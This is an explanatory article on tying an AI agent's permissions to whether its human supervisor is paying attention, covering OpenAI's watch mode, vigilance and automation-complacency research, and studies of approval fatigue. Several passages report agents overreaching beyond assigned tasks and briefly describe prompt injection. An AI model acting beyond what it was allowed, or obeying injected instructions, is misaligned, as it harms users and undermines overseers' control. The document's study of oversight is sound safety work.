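# Shrinking an AI agent's permissions when its human supervisor stops paying attention

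## What it means to link an agent's permissions to its supervisor's attention

An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, without a person directing each one. It might run commands, send messages or change records, and usually someone is responsible for noticing when it goes wrong and stopping it. In some designs, the agent may do less, or nothing at all, once that person seems to have stopped supervising it. The clearest publicly released example is "watch mode", which OpenAI released in January 2025 as part of an agent named Operator.

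OpenAI's Operator worked in its own web browser, where it read screenshots and clicked, scrolled and typed, so a user could tell it to order groceries or clear out an inbox and then do something else. On certain websites, though, the user had to stay. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety document for the release, Operator paused when the user became inactive or navigated away from the page, and the user could resume the task on returning. In the card's Gmail example, a notice told the user to monitor the site if the task was to continue, warned that the site handles sensitive data, and offered two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task". OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Operator* (2025), gave email and financial services as the kinds of site concerned and explained that close supervision would let users catch mistakes directly.

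OpenAI wanted someone there partly because of the errors it found in testing. It ran the model, without added safeguards, on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected people to set, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within a few minutes. OpenAI judged the other five to be, to some degree, irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. Three of the five happened in email, where watch mode applied. Timing matters because a user has to see a misdirected email before it is sent to be able to stop it.

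The system card does not show that watch mode fixed this. OpenAI credits a different safeguard, confirmations, in which the agent asks the user before it finalizes an action such as sending an email or completing a purchase. It says confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by roughly 90%, but does not explain how it arrived at that number. On a test set of 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, the finished model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. The card has no comparable figure for watch mode, so it is unknown how many mistakes a watching user would have caught. Watch mode appears only once in the test results, in connection with prompt injection, an attack in which text on a web page or in a message tricks an agent into following a stranger's instructions. After training the model to resist 31 such scenarios, OpenAI considered one still truly concerning. A separate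 automated monitor caught that one, and OpenAI says watch mode covered it too.

### What became of watch mode

OpenAI kept watch mode in the products that followed Operator. When it replaced Operator's underlying model in May 2025, OpenAI still required watch mode on high-risk sites such as email, and its addendum (OpenAI, 2025) listed the feature as a defense against both the agent's own mistakes and prompt injection. In July, Operator became part of ChatGPT agent. In October, OpenAI put that agent into Atlas, a web browser built around ChatGPT. According to *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (OpenAI, 2025), the agent would pause "to ensure you're watching" on specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions.

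According to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), Atlas required the user to keep the tab active and paused the agent if the user moved away. The rule did not include inactivity, which had been enough to pause Operator. OpenAI compared watching an agent on a banking site to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car.

It is less clear whether the rule worked as described. The day after Atlas launched, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reported in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that he had tried the agent on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and on an online bank. Watch mode did not seem to trigger on either site, and Atlas kept navigating even after he switched to another application. This was one person's quick trial, and the feature may have been working as designed. OpenAI had promised the pause only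 on "specific" sites, which may not have included that bank. A tab can also remain the active tab in its browser while another program covers the whole screen, but in that case the feature would still have let the agent work unwatched.

Even when watch mode works, it also removes much of the benefit of delegating a task, because users have to stay on the page when they wanted to stop thinking about the task. *Introducing Operator* describes running several tasks at once, but two tasks on sensitive sites could not both proceed if each paused whenever the user left its page. In February 2026, OpenAI made the Atlas agent more persistent on tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails, according to the release notes in *ChatGPT Atlas*. If Atlas still counted email as sensitive, the user had to stay on the page for the whole job.

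By then people wanted agents they could leave alone. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) recalled the site's complaint, after testing Atlas, that automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes, which limited their use for ongoing or complex work. This limit on how long the agent kept going is separate from the tab rule, but both frustrate users who want to hand over a job and leave. OpenAI responded on 9 July 2026 with ChatGPT Work. Its announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), describes an agent that can work on a project for hours and run scheduled tasks while the user is away from both computer and phone.

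OpenAI then discontinued the products that had watch mode. Its help page *ChatGPT agent* still listed watch mode among the safeguards, below a later notice that the product was no longer available. OpenAI set 9 August as the date Atlas would stop working, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said that Atlas's agent functions were moving into ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. These closures do not show that watch mode failed. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributed the Atlas closure to OpenAI cutting side projects to catch up with its rival Anthropic.

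The successor is a "cloud browser" that ChatGPT Work operates on a remote computer. At launch, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it could visit only public pages and could not sign in or pay, though its tasks already continued after the user had left. OpenAI has since extended it to sites where the user signs in, and gives examples such as reconciling invoices and updating records in accounting software. A task can now continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. It pauses when the agent needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, but OpenAI mentions no pause for a user who has stopped watching. Watch mode therefore appears to be gone from OpenAI's main browsing agent, although the company has not said in any of these documents that it removed it. The ChatGPT desktop app has a second browser, in which the user can watch the agent work on screen,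 but OpenAI doesn't say in its comparison of the two browsers whether the user ever has to.

Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI*, a guide for developers who build on the model behind Operator, advises them to ensure that a user is actively monitoring the agent on sensitive sites. It leaves them to build this "watch mode" themselves, and suggests collecting data on whether the user is engaging with the application.

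### Terms

A permission is anything an agent may do without further approval. This includes reading as well as acting. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* uses the term for both taking information from a connected account and acting on the user's behalf. The supervisor is the person expected to notice and stop the agent's mistakes. For Operator, this was the user, but a company may assign an employee to watch an agent that works for other people, or to watch several agents at once.

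With attention-linked permissions, an agent is allowed to do less when signals suggest that nobody is supervising it. Many products ask for attention without making anything depend on it. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, for instance, advises users to "stay close" when money, important files or messages in their name are at stake, but this is only a recommendation. The user sets the agent's permissions by choosing a mode, which determines how often the agent must ask for approval.

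A lapse is a period in which the supervisor is absent, or is present but not checking what the agent does. The second case causes most of the difficulty, because everyday speech doesn't separate presence, activity and attention. A supervisor is present when they are at the screen with the agent's work in view, active when they produce input by moving a mouse or typing, and paying attention when they compare what the agent is doing with what it should be doing. A supervisor reading a phone under the desk is present but inactive. Another might be typing a new request and not notice that the agent is deleting the wrong labels on the same page. A supervisor who reads a draft closely before it goes out may not touch the mouse for a minute, and a program that counts clicks would record the same thing if they had left.

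Software can roughly observe the first two conditions, but it has to infer the third. Operator's rule used activity and presence on the page, while the Atlas rule used only whether a tab was active. OpenAI wrote that the Atlas rule "ensures you stay aware", but an active tab doesn't show that the user is aware.

### The parts of the design

Anyone who links an agent's permissions to its supervisor's attention has to make four decisions. Watch mode is a useful example because it uses the simplest available option for most of them.

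Linking permissions to attention requires a signal, which is an observable event or state that stands in for attention, and a timer, which sets how long the signal may be missing before the system responds and what warnings the supervisor gets in the meantime. The system card does not give the length of inactivity that paused Operator. The timer's length matters a good deal for fast agents, because an agent that takes one action every three seconds takes 20 actions during a one-minute timer. Unattended exposure is the time, or the number of actions, between the start of a lapse in attention and the moment permissions are cut. Shortening the timer reduces this exposure but also leaves the supervisor less room for an innocent pause.

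The builder must also choose which permissions to withdraw and in what order. Watch mode had no such order because it stopped the whole task. A finer design might immediately take away sending, paying and deleting but let the agent keep reading and drafting, so that the supervisor returns to find work waiting and no harm done. Finally, the builder needs a rule for restoring permissions. In Operator's Gmail example, the user came back and clicked "Monitor task". That click is decent evidence that a person has returned, but much weaker evidence that they have looked at what the agent did before it paused.

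### Neighbors of the idea

Attention-linked permissions are different from a kill switch, though people often use that term for them. A kill switch works only if somebody notices the trouble, decides to act and gets to the button. ChatGPT agent had a kill switch. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue of agent products, records that the user could pause or stop the agent at any time, and lists watch mode separately. Attention-linked permissions are for lapses in attention, when nobody is in a position to press the button. They do little when a supervisor watches carefully but fails to recognize a mistake.

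Linking an agent's permissions to its supervisor's attention resembles an older safeguard, the dead-man's control, which stops a machine when its operator lets go or becomes incapacitated. On many lawn mowers, the engine runs only while the user squeezes a bar against the handle, so it stops without anyone having to decide that something has gone wrong. But the bar responds only to grip, so the blade keeps turning if the user holds on while looking away. Railways found the same weakness in their driving cabs and added vigilance devices, which require the driver to respond at intervals. A mower can stop safely almost anywhere, but an AI agent that stops halfway through moving records from one database to another may leave both of them wrong.

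"Dead man's switch" is also a name for arrangements that start an action when their owner stops responding, such as a service that sends out stored letters if an account holder stops logging in. If the owner is only on holiday, the letters still go out and can't be recalled. Attention-linked permissions, by contrast, should only subtract from what the agent may do, apart from any steps it needs to leave an interrupted task in decent order.

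Linking permissions to attention is worth building only if a design can detect lapses in attention and cutting permissions after a lapse helps. Detection can fail in two ways. A design can leave permissions in place when nobody is checking (a missed lapse), or withdraw them from a supervisor who was paying attention (a false cut). OpenAI's figures don't show whether cutting permissions helps, because the reduction in risk was attributed to confirmations, which work even if nobody has been watching in between, provided that the person who answers reads the question. A pause has to prevent enough of the harm that confirmations would let through to justify the interrupted work and the hours people spend looking at a screen.

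## How and when supervisors' attention lapses

A designer who wants to detect lapses needs to know how soon supervisors stop checking, which of them do, and what makes it worse.

The oldest evidence comes from British radar observers in the Second World War. On long flights over the Bay of Biscay, they watched their screens for blips that indicated German submarines, and the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, describes the observers as extensively trained and obviously motivated, so they didn't miss the blips out of ignorance or laziness.

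### Watching for something rare

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In the experiment he published in 1948, people watched a pointer travel around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, moving the same distance every second. They had to report when it occasionally moved twice as far. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that this happened 12 times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred called for a response. Some people watched for an hour, others for two hours, and another group for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break in between.

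Accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then more gradually for the rest of the two-hour watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories that show people missing roughly 15% to 33% of the targets at the start, and about 10 to 20 percentage points more by the end.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* cites evidence from many experiments that the decline in attention is complete 20 to 35 minutes into a monitoring session, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15 minutes. The decline can appear within the first few minutes when conditions are especially demanding.

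People detect fewer targets when targets are rare, or when they can't predict when or where one will appear. They also do worse when events that need no response come quickly. Supervisors of AI agents often face some of these conditions. For example, a coding agent that prints a line for every file it opens produces a fast stream of harmless events and occasionally a harmful one.

Watching several agents at once may be harder still, but the evidence is mixed. In one experiment, the performance of people monitoring three displays declined from the first target. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed many targets throughout. So even a supervisor whose checking never gets worse may have been checking badly from the start.

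Mackworth also tried to stop the decline. A half-hour break after the first half hour fully restored performance. Another group had to wait for a telephone call during the watch. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but they improved sharply when they received a message after an hour urging them to try harder. The interruption may have helped more than the encouragement, because warning people in advance to be especially alert at a certain point in the watch had no effect. Jenkins later found that interrupting people for 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Of these measures, telling supervisors to pay attention is the easiest for a product to implement but has the least support.

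Psychologists still disagree about what declines during a watch. It may be sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, or the criterion, which is how sure a person has to be before reporting one. A person whose criterion has risen reports fewer real targets but also raises fewer false alarms, while a person who has lost sensitivity gets worse at telling targets from non-targets. Early experiments in the 1960s pointed in opposite directions. *The vigilance decrement* gives weight to a simpler possibility, that people stop attending to the display for part of the watch because they look away, daydream or doze. That also lowers both correct reports and false alarms, so it is hard to tell apart from the other explanations.

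This dispute matters to designers because software has some chance of detecting that a supervisor has looked away, but much less chance of detecting that one who reads every command has become reluctant to object. That reluctance may come from having learned, correctly, that nearly every command is fine.

### Relying on automation that usually works

Mackworth's watchers had a single task and did it without help, whereas an agent's supervisor usually has other work to do and the agent is usually right. A flight simulation from the 1990s is closer to the supervisor's situation.

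In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

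After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. This was the first experimental evidence that automation complacency, meaning poorer checking of an automated system than the task requires, affects performance. The constant condition included a routine that was constantly poor, so the steadiness of the automation seems to matter as well as its quality. Visible drops in reliability prompt people to check a routine, and making an agent behave more consistently may remove those prompts.

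The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and participants detected failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was. This is probably because people with several tasks take attention away from whichever one seems to be running well without them. The finding lends some support to Operator's old rule that users had to stay on the page, which at least kept them from working in another tab.

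A supervisor with nothing else to do may still lose alertness, as Mackworth's watchers did. The simulator sessions lasted only half an hour each, while the clock test ran for up to two hours, and the two used different targets and displays. The safest reading is that competing work causes one kind of lapse and long uneventful watching causes another. Someone who supervises an agent all afternoon while answering email is exposed to both.

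In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated aid when it is wrong. People with this bias overlook problems that the aid fails to mention and take wrong actions that it recommends. The bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second supervisor would not necessarily help. Training can still teach a supervisor what a dangerous command looks like, but a designer should not count on it to keep people checking.

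Lapses also leave supervisors badly prepared to step in. Bainbridge (1983) wrote that when a machine does most of the work in an industrial process, the operator is left to monitor it and to take over or call someone more experienced if it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill, and working out what has gone wrong requires an understanding of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly hasn't had that time and must make decisions with very little information.

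Bainbridge also thought monitoring was nearly impossible. A passage quoted in *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about the article, cites Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm would therefore have to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who would notice if the alarm failed. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates another of the article's points, that companies install automation because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than a person, and then ask a person to make sure it is working.

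Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents. They point out that users have to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps, and that the agent produces reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can review them. Users then take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of AI erodes the skills needed for supervision. Their evidence comes partly from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, so it is weaker than the experimental evidence on lapses within a single session.

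### Approving an agent's commands

The most direct evidence about agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in manual mode asks the user before it runs commands or modifies files. Anthropic engineers reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic later put the approval rate at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

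Users can approve nearly every command and still be checking them. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more informative because it suggests that they can say no to the agent. However, they may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, which happens less often with a single command.

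To find out whether people were reading permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, an ordinary permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

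Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught the dangerous command. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (an AI model that judges each action before it runs) replaces the human approver. The classifier blocked 937 (89%), and its performance did not change with session length.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier had let through. The classifier missed 116 commands in total, so adding a human check would have caught about one in 20 of its misses.

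Anthropic had an interest in this result because it built the classifier, was promoting longer unattended work, and published the figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The study also has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk and may have clicked more freely. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while real mistakes are often subtle. Each tester also saw only one such command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different testers rather than the same people as they tire. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

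These weaknesses make the exact percentages doubtful, but only very large errors would change the conclusion. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

Anthropic's data from real use suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also presumably chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

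Many users have also reduced how often the agent asks for permission. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts altogether. Those sessions have no approvals from which to judge whether the user is still checking.

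The comparison is with what people typically do, and careful people may do far better. Anthropic's engineers had earlier tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and it missed 17% of them. They wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a user who carefully reviews every action, and the company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Designers have difficulty telling careful reviewers from careless ones because the system receives the same click from both.

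### What supervisors report about themselves

Software developers report similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The survey found that 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. It also found that 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

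In the interviews, one developer had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. A third, with three hours left before a deadline, would not read anything and would just test the result afterwards.

However, respondents' inattention was selective. Three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. About a third supervised an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, much like the people who had the steady automation in the flight simulator. Of the developers, 52.3% check the result after the agent has finished, which can be sensible when mistakes are easy to undo.

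The volunteers were describing their own behavior and probably overstated how attentive they were. Seventy percent said they paid close attention to permissions, while 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. The two groups and settings differ too much to compare directly, but the gap is a good reason not to let supervisors certify their own attention.

People outside software face the same kind of prompt when an agent books travel or sorts their mail. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, such as handling an inbox and organizing a trip to the airport. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and the other seven overreached by going beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages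 or buying a $25 lounge pass. The session took about 11 minutes.

Yan divided the participants among three designs. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. People in the third group set rules beforehand for reading private information, spending, sending and deleting, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

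| Design | Average prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model decides some, person decides the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Person sets rules beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the task, and they usually said yes. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Participants in all three groups still reported a high degree of control.

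The ranking of the three designs is less certain than it looks. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, and after correction for multiple comparisons, only the rules group's difference from the group that decided every action remained statistically reliable. The approval rates in the last column also aren't directly comparable, because people in the rules group saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask".

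It is also unclear how many of these approvals were lapses. Eleven minutes leaves little time for fatigue, and people were selective about what they approved. In the group that decided everything, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let the agent post publicly that they were traveling. Someone who approved the call may have read the prompt and thought the call was a good idea. Yan counts it as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but shrinking the agent's permissions during lapses would not prevent a call that someone had deliberately approved.

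Yan's participants stopped a much larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. The vigilance experiments suggest that this was partly because unwanted actions came up more often in Yan's study. Seven of the 18 actions there were overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The plain-language descriptions in Yan's study may also have helped. Either way, supervisors are more likely to miss an agent's mistakes when they are rare, and mistakes will become rarer as agents improve.

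### What a design has to allow for

A design should treat lapses as a normal part of supervision, since they affect even trained and motivated people and often begin within a single session. Much of the decline comes before the familiar half-hour mark, so a design can't safely assume that attention will hold until then. For someone answering prompts, the number of prompts may matter more than the minutes. A developer who had to answer a prompt every ten seconds would reach 50 prompts in a little over eight minutes.

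Asking the supervisor more questions therefore may not help. Each extra prompt is another chance to catch a mistake, but it may also make the supervisor less likely to read the next one. A supervisor who has been asked to approve many harmless file edits may not read carefully when the agent asks to run a command that deletes a database.

In Anthropic's study, all 910 people who approved the dangerous command were at the screen and responding at the time. A rule that counted any click as a sign of attention would have treated those approvals as proof that supervision was working and restarted its timer.

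## Choosing the signal: does inactivity show that nobody is supervising?

A lack of clicks may not show that a supervisor has stopped checking the agent's work, if clicking does not show that they are checking it. A designer still has to choose a signal, and six are practical for an agent that works on a computer. The table lists them roughly by how much they show about the supervisor, from least to most. A token response is a click, key press or approval that someone gives from habit, without looking at what it concerns.

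| Signal | What it establishes | What it misses | Cost | Intrusion on the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page in view | The agent's work is on the screen | An empty chair, or a person looking at a phone | Almost none | Slight |
| Recent input | Somebody has just used the computer | People who read without typing, and people who type about something else | Almost none | Slight if the program keeps only the time of the last input, greater if it logs every key |
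| Gaze | The supervisor's eyes point at the work | People who look at a problem and don't act on it | A camera or eye tracker, and calibration | High |
| Reply to a prompt | Somebody was there and able to respond | Token responses | Little software, but repeated interruptions | Disruptive, though it records little |
| Review time relative to difficulty | The supervisor had time to check | People who check the wrong thing, or who walk away with the prompt open | An estimate of how hard each review is | High, because it creates a record of how someone works |
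| Rate of disagreement | The supervisor sometimes says no | Whether the refusals were right | Many decisions per person | High, for the same reason |

The stronger signals also take longer to detect. A program can detect within a second that a page has gone out of view, but it needs dozens of decisions to detect that someone has become less willing to object, so the last two signals are poor triggers for cutting permissions immediately. None of the six shows that the supervisor would catch a mistake. A designer can test that more directly by planting one.

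### Page in view and recent input

Checking whether the agent's page is on the screen catches one common kind of lapse. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who regularly use agents, nearly all several times a day. Eleven said they switched to another work task while an agent ran, which often means leaving its page. But seven also turned to their phones or social media, and the check would miss someone who picks up a phone while the agent's page stays on the screen. Other participants opened a second tab to write notes or ask questions about the task. A rule requiring the page to stay in view would cut the agent's permissions while they were thinking about its work.

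Ten of the 12 participants said they often watched the agent to catch errors, and one had stopped a run after noticing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But watching didn't guarantee effective supervision. One participant missed the end of runs "all the time" despite watching for it. Another couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it."

Recent input at least shows that somebody is using the computer. But in the most direct test, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), attentive supervisors produced less of it than inattentive ones. The 36 participants had six short Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent defect", an error that passed the automatic checks. One function, for example, ignored refunds when calculating a customer's balance. Participants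 could find such an error only by reading the code, thinking through the requirements or devising their own test.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. They spent 62.2% of the time not typing in those tasks, compared with 42.5% in the tasks where the defect remained. How fast they typed and how far they moved the cursor made no difference. People probably stop typing to read and think, although the researchers could not observe the thinking.

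The study compares better and worse supervision by people who were all in a laboratory with the task in front of them. It does not show how an attentive person's silence differs from an absent person's, which limits its use for designing inactivity timers. The tasks were also short, averaging less than 11 minutes even when participants found the defect, so hardly anyone could have been silent for ten minutes at a stretch.

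### Silence as a way of supervising

Experienced users seem to supervise with fewer clicks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new Claude Code users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so that doesn't necessarily show growing complacency. Users with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. Someone who works this way may give no input while the agent is doing well, and an inactivity rule would treat the whole period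 as a lapse in supervision.

The figures fit that reading but don't establish it. Anthropic reports the two trends separately, so the people who interrupt may not be the people who turned approvals off. Even the experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and nobody knows how many of those turns they watched. Some interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and a user could easily discover a stuck agent after being away.

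Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push new users toward approving every step. Software is easier to test than most other work, so the same habits might be less safe in other fields. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in showing that people can still oversee it when it works unattended for longer. Still, the study makes it hard to defend a rule that treats every inactive user as absent.

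People differ in how they supervise, too. According to *From Watching to Steering* (2026), which describes a tool for following a coding agent's steps, some users cared mainly about the final result, while others inspected the steps often to keep a sense of control. Nobody in the study monitored the whole record continuously. Judging attention by a single expected pattern of clicks would give the wrong result for at least some of these users.

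Turn length is also a practical problem, because an inactivity timer would matter mostly during long turns, when even a careful user has the least reason to type. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, so a ten-minute timer would never run out during a typical turn. Long turns are rare, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes.

### Eyes on the hazard

An eye-tracking camera seems able to detect a supervisor who is reading without typing or clicking. The best evidence on whether it can comes from partly automated cars, whose drivers, much like an agent's supervisor, watch a system that is nearly always right.

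*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The car drove itself very reliably behind another vehicle for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. In two of the experiments, which involved 76 drivers, the test car did not respond to the obstacle, so the drivers had to steer or brake to avoid it. Twenty-one of them (28%) were looking at the obstacle when they hit it.

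Sixteen of these drivers had received written instructions, and the other 60 had attended training, which covered the need to intervene for objects in the lane. Reminders appeared when drivers looked away from the road too much, and these worked well at keeping their eyes on the road. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed videos of the same 76 drivers and found that all but one looked at the road throughout the last two seconds. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help either. Nine of the 30 who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to.

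All 21 drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle, and none of the 26 drivers with low trust crashed. An earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite found that 95% of those who crashed had expected the automation to act. The drivers gave these answers after the event, so the crash may have influenced what they said. The setting was also artificial, with no other traffic and a test leader in the back seat, and drivers on a public road might react sooner. But the experiment shows that a person can see a hazard and still leave it to the machine. A supervisor might likewise read a command that deletes a folder and assume that the agent has already made a copy.

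Gaze over a longer period may be more useful than gaze at the critical moment. Researchers who examined the 30 minutes before the obstacle appeared found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Slow reactions to the reminders also predicted crashes, as did unusually concentrated staring at the center of the road, which a rule that only required eyes on the road would miss.

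For computer work, the evidence is weaker still. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their participants' gaze with smart glasses. Overall, participants made fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per minute in tasks where they fixed the silent defect than in tasks where they missed it. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other made more fixations per minute in the task where they succeeded. A designer could not set a sensible threshold from these results. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish successful supervision from failure.

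The equipment also excludes some people or works poorly for them. The glasses study accepted only participants who could work without their prescription glasses. In *Adaptive automation*, an experiment in which a car's automation switched on when the driver looked away, the eye tracker sometimes failed to detect the driver's eyes, and it worked less well for some drivers than for others. If a system counted a missing reading as inattention, it would wrongly cut the agent's permissions more often for those people.

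### Replies, review time and disagreement

A program can instead prompt the supervisor to respond. This distinguishes a supervisor who is reading quietly from one who has left, because only the first can answer. But a supervisor can also respond without paying attention. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, and confirming that you are present takes even less thought.

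Prompts can also get in the way of the task. Some cars require the driver to nudge the steering wheel periodically. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports that one driver forgot to do this while listening to music or talking on the phone, and the car beeped and handed back control. Another driver found it hard to show that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching off the automation. A supervisor who has to click inside a window that the agent is operating could have a similar problem.

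The last two signals in the table are patterns across many reviews. Mitchell and colleagues propose several such measures. One warning sign is that reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Another is that review time does not rise as the agent's actions become more complex. Comparing review time with difficulty is essential because three seconds is more than enough time to review a command that lists the files in a folder, but far too little for one that rewrites a payroll program.

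The silent-defect experiment gives this idea some support. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference was presumably time spent repairing the code, so the difference in checking time was probably smaller.

Time also can't show whether someone checked the right thing. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the required one, but in 23 of those the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example they already had or telling the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant.

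Difficulty is also hard to estimate. The share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and Dissanayake and colleagues did not anticipate this gap when they piloted the study. If researchers who wrote the tasks and planted the errors could not tell how hard the tasks were to review, software will struggle to do so for an agent's output.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how often the supervisor disagrees with the agent, and whether this falls over time or as the work gets more complex. A fall may mean that the supervisor has given up objecting, or that the agent has improved. Their third measure is whether the supervisor asks for more information when the stakes rise. They reason that people who no longer ask questions are probably no longer reviewing. The paper does not test how well any of the three measures detects lapses.

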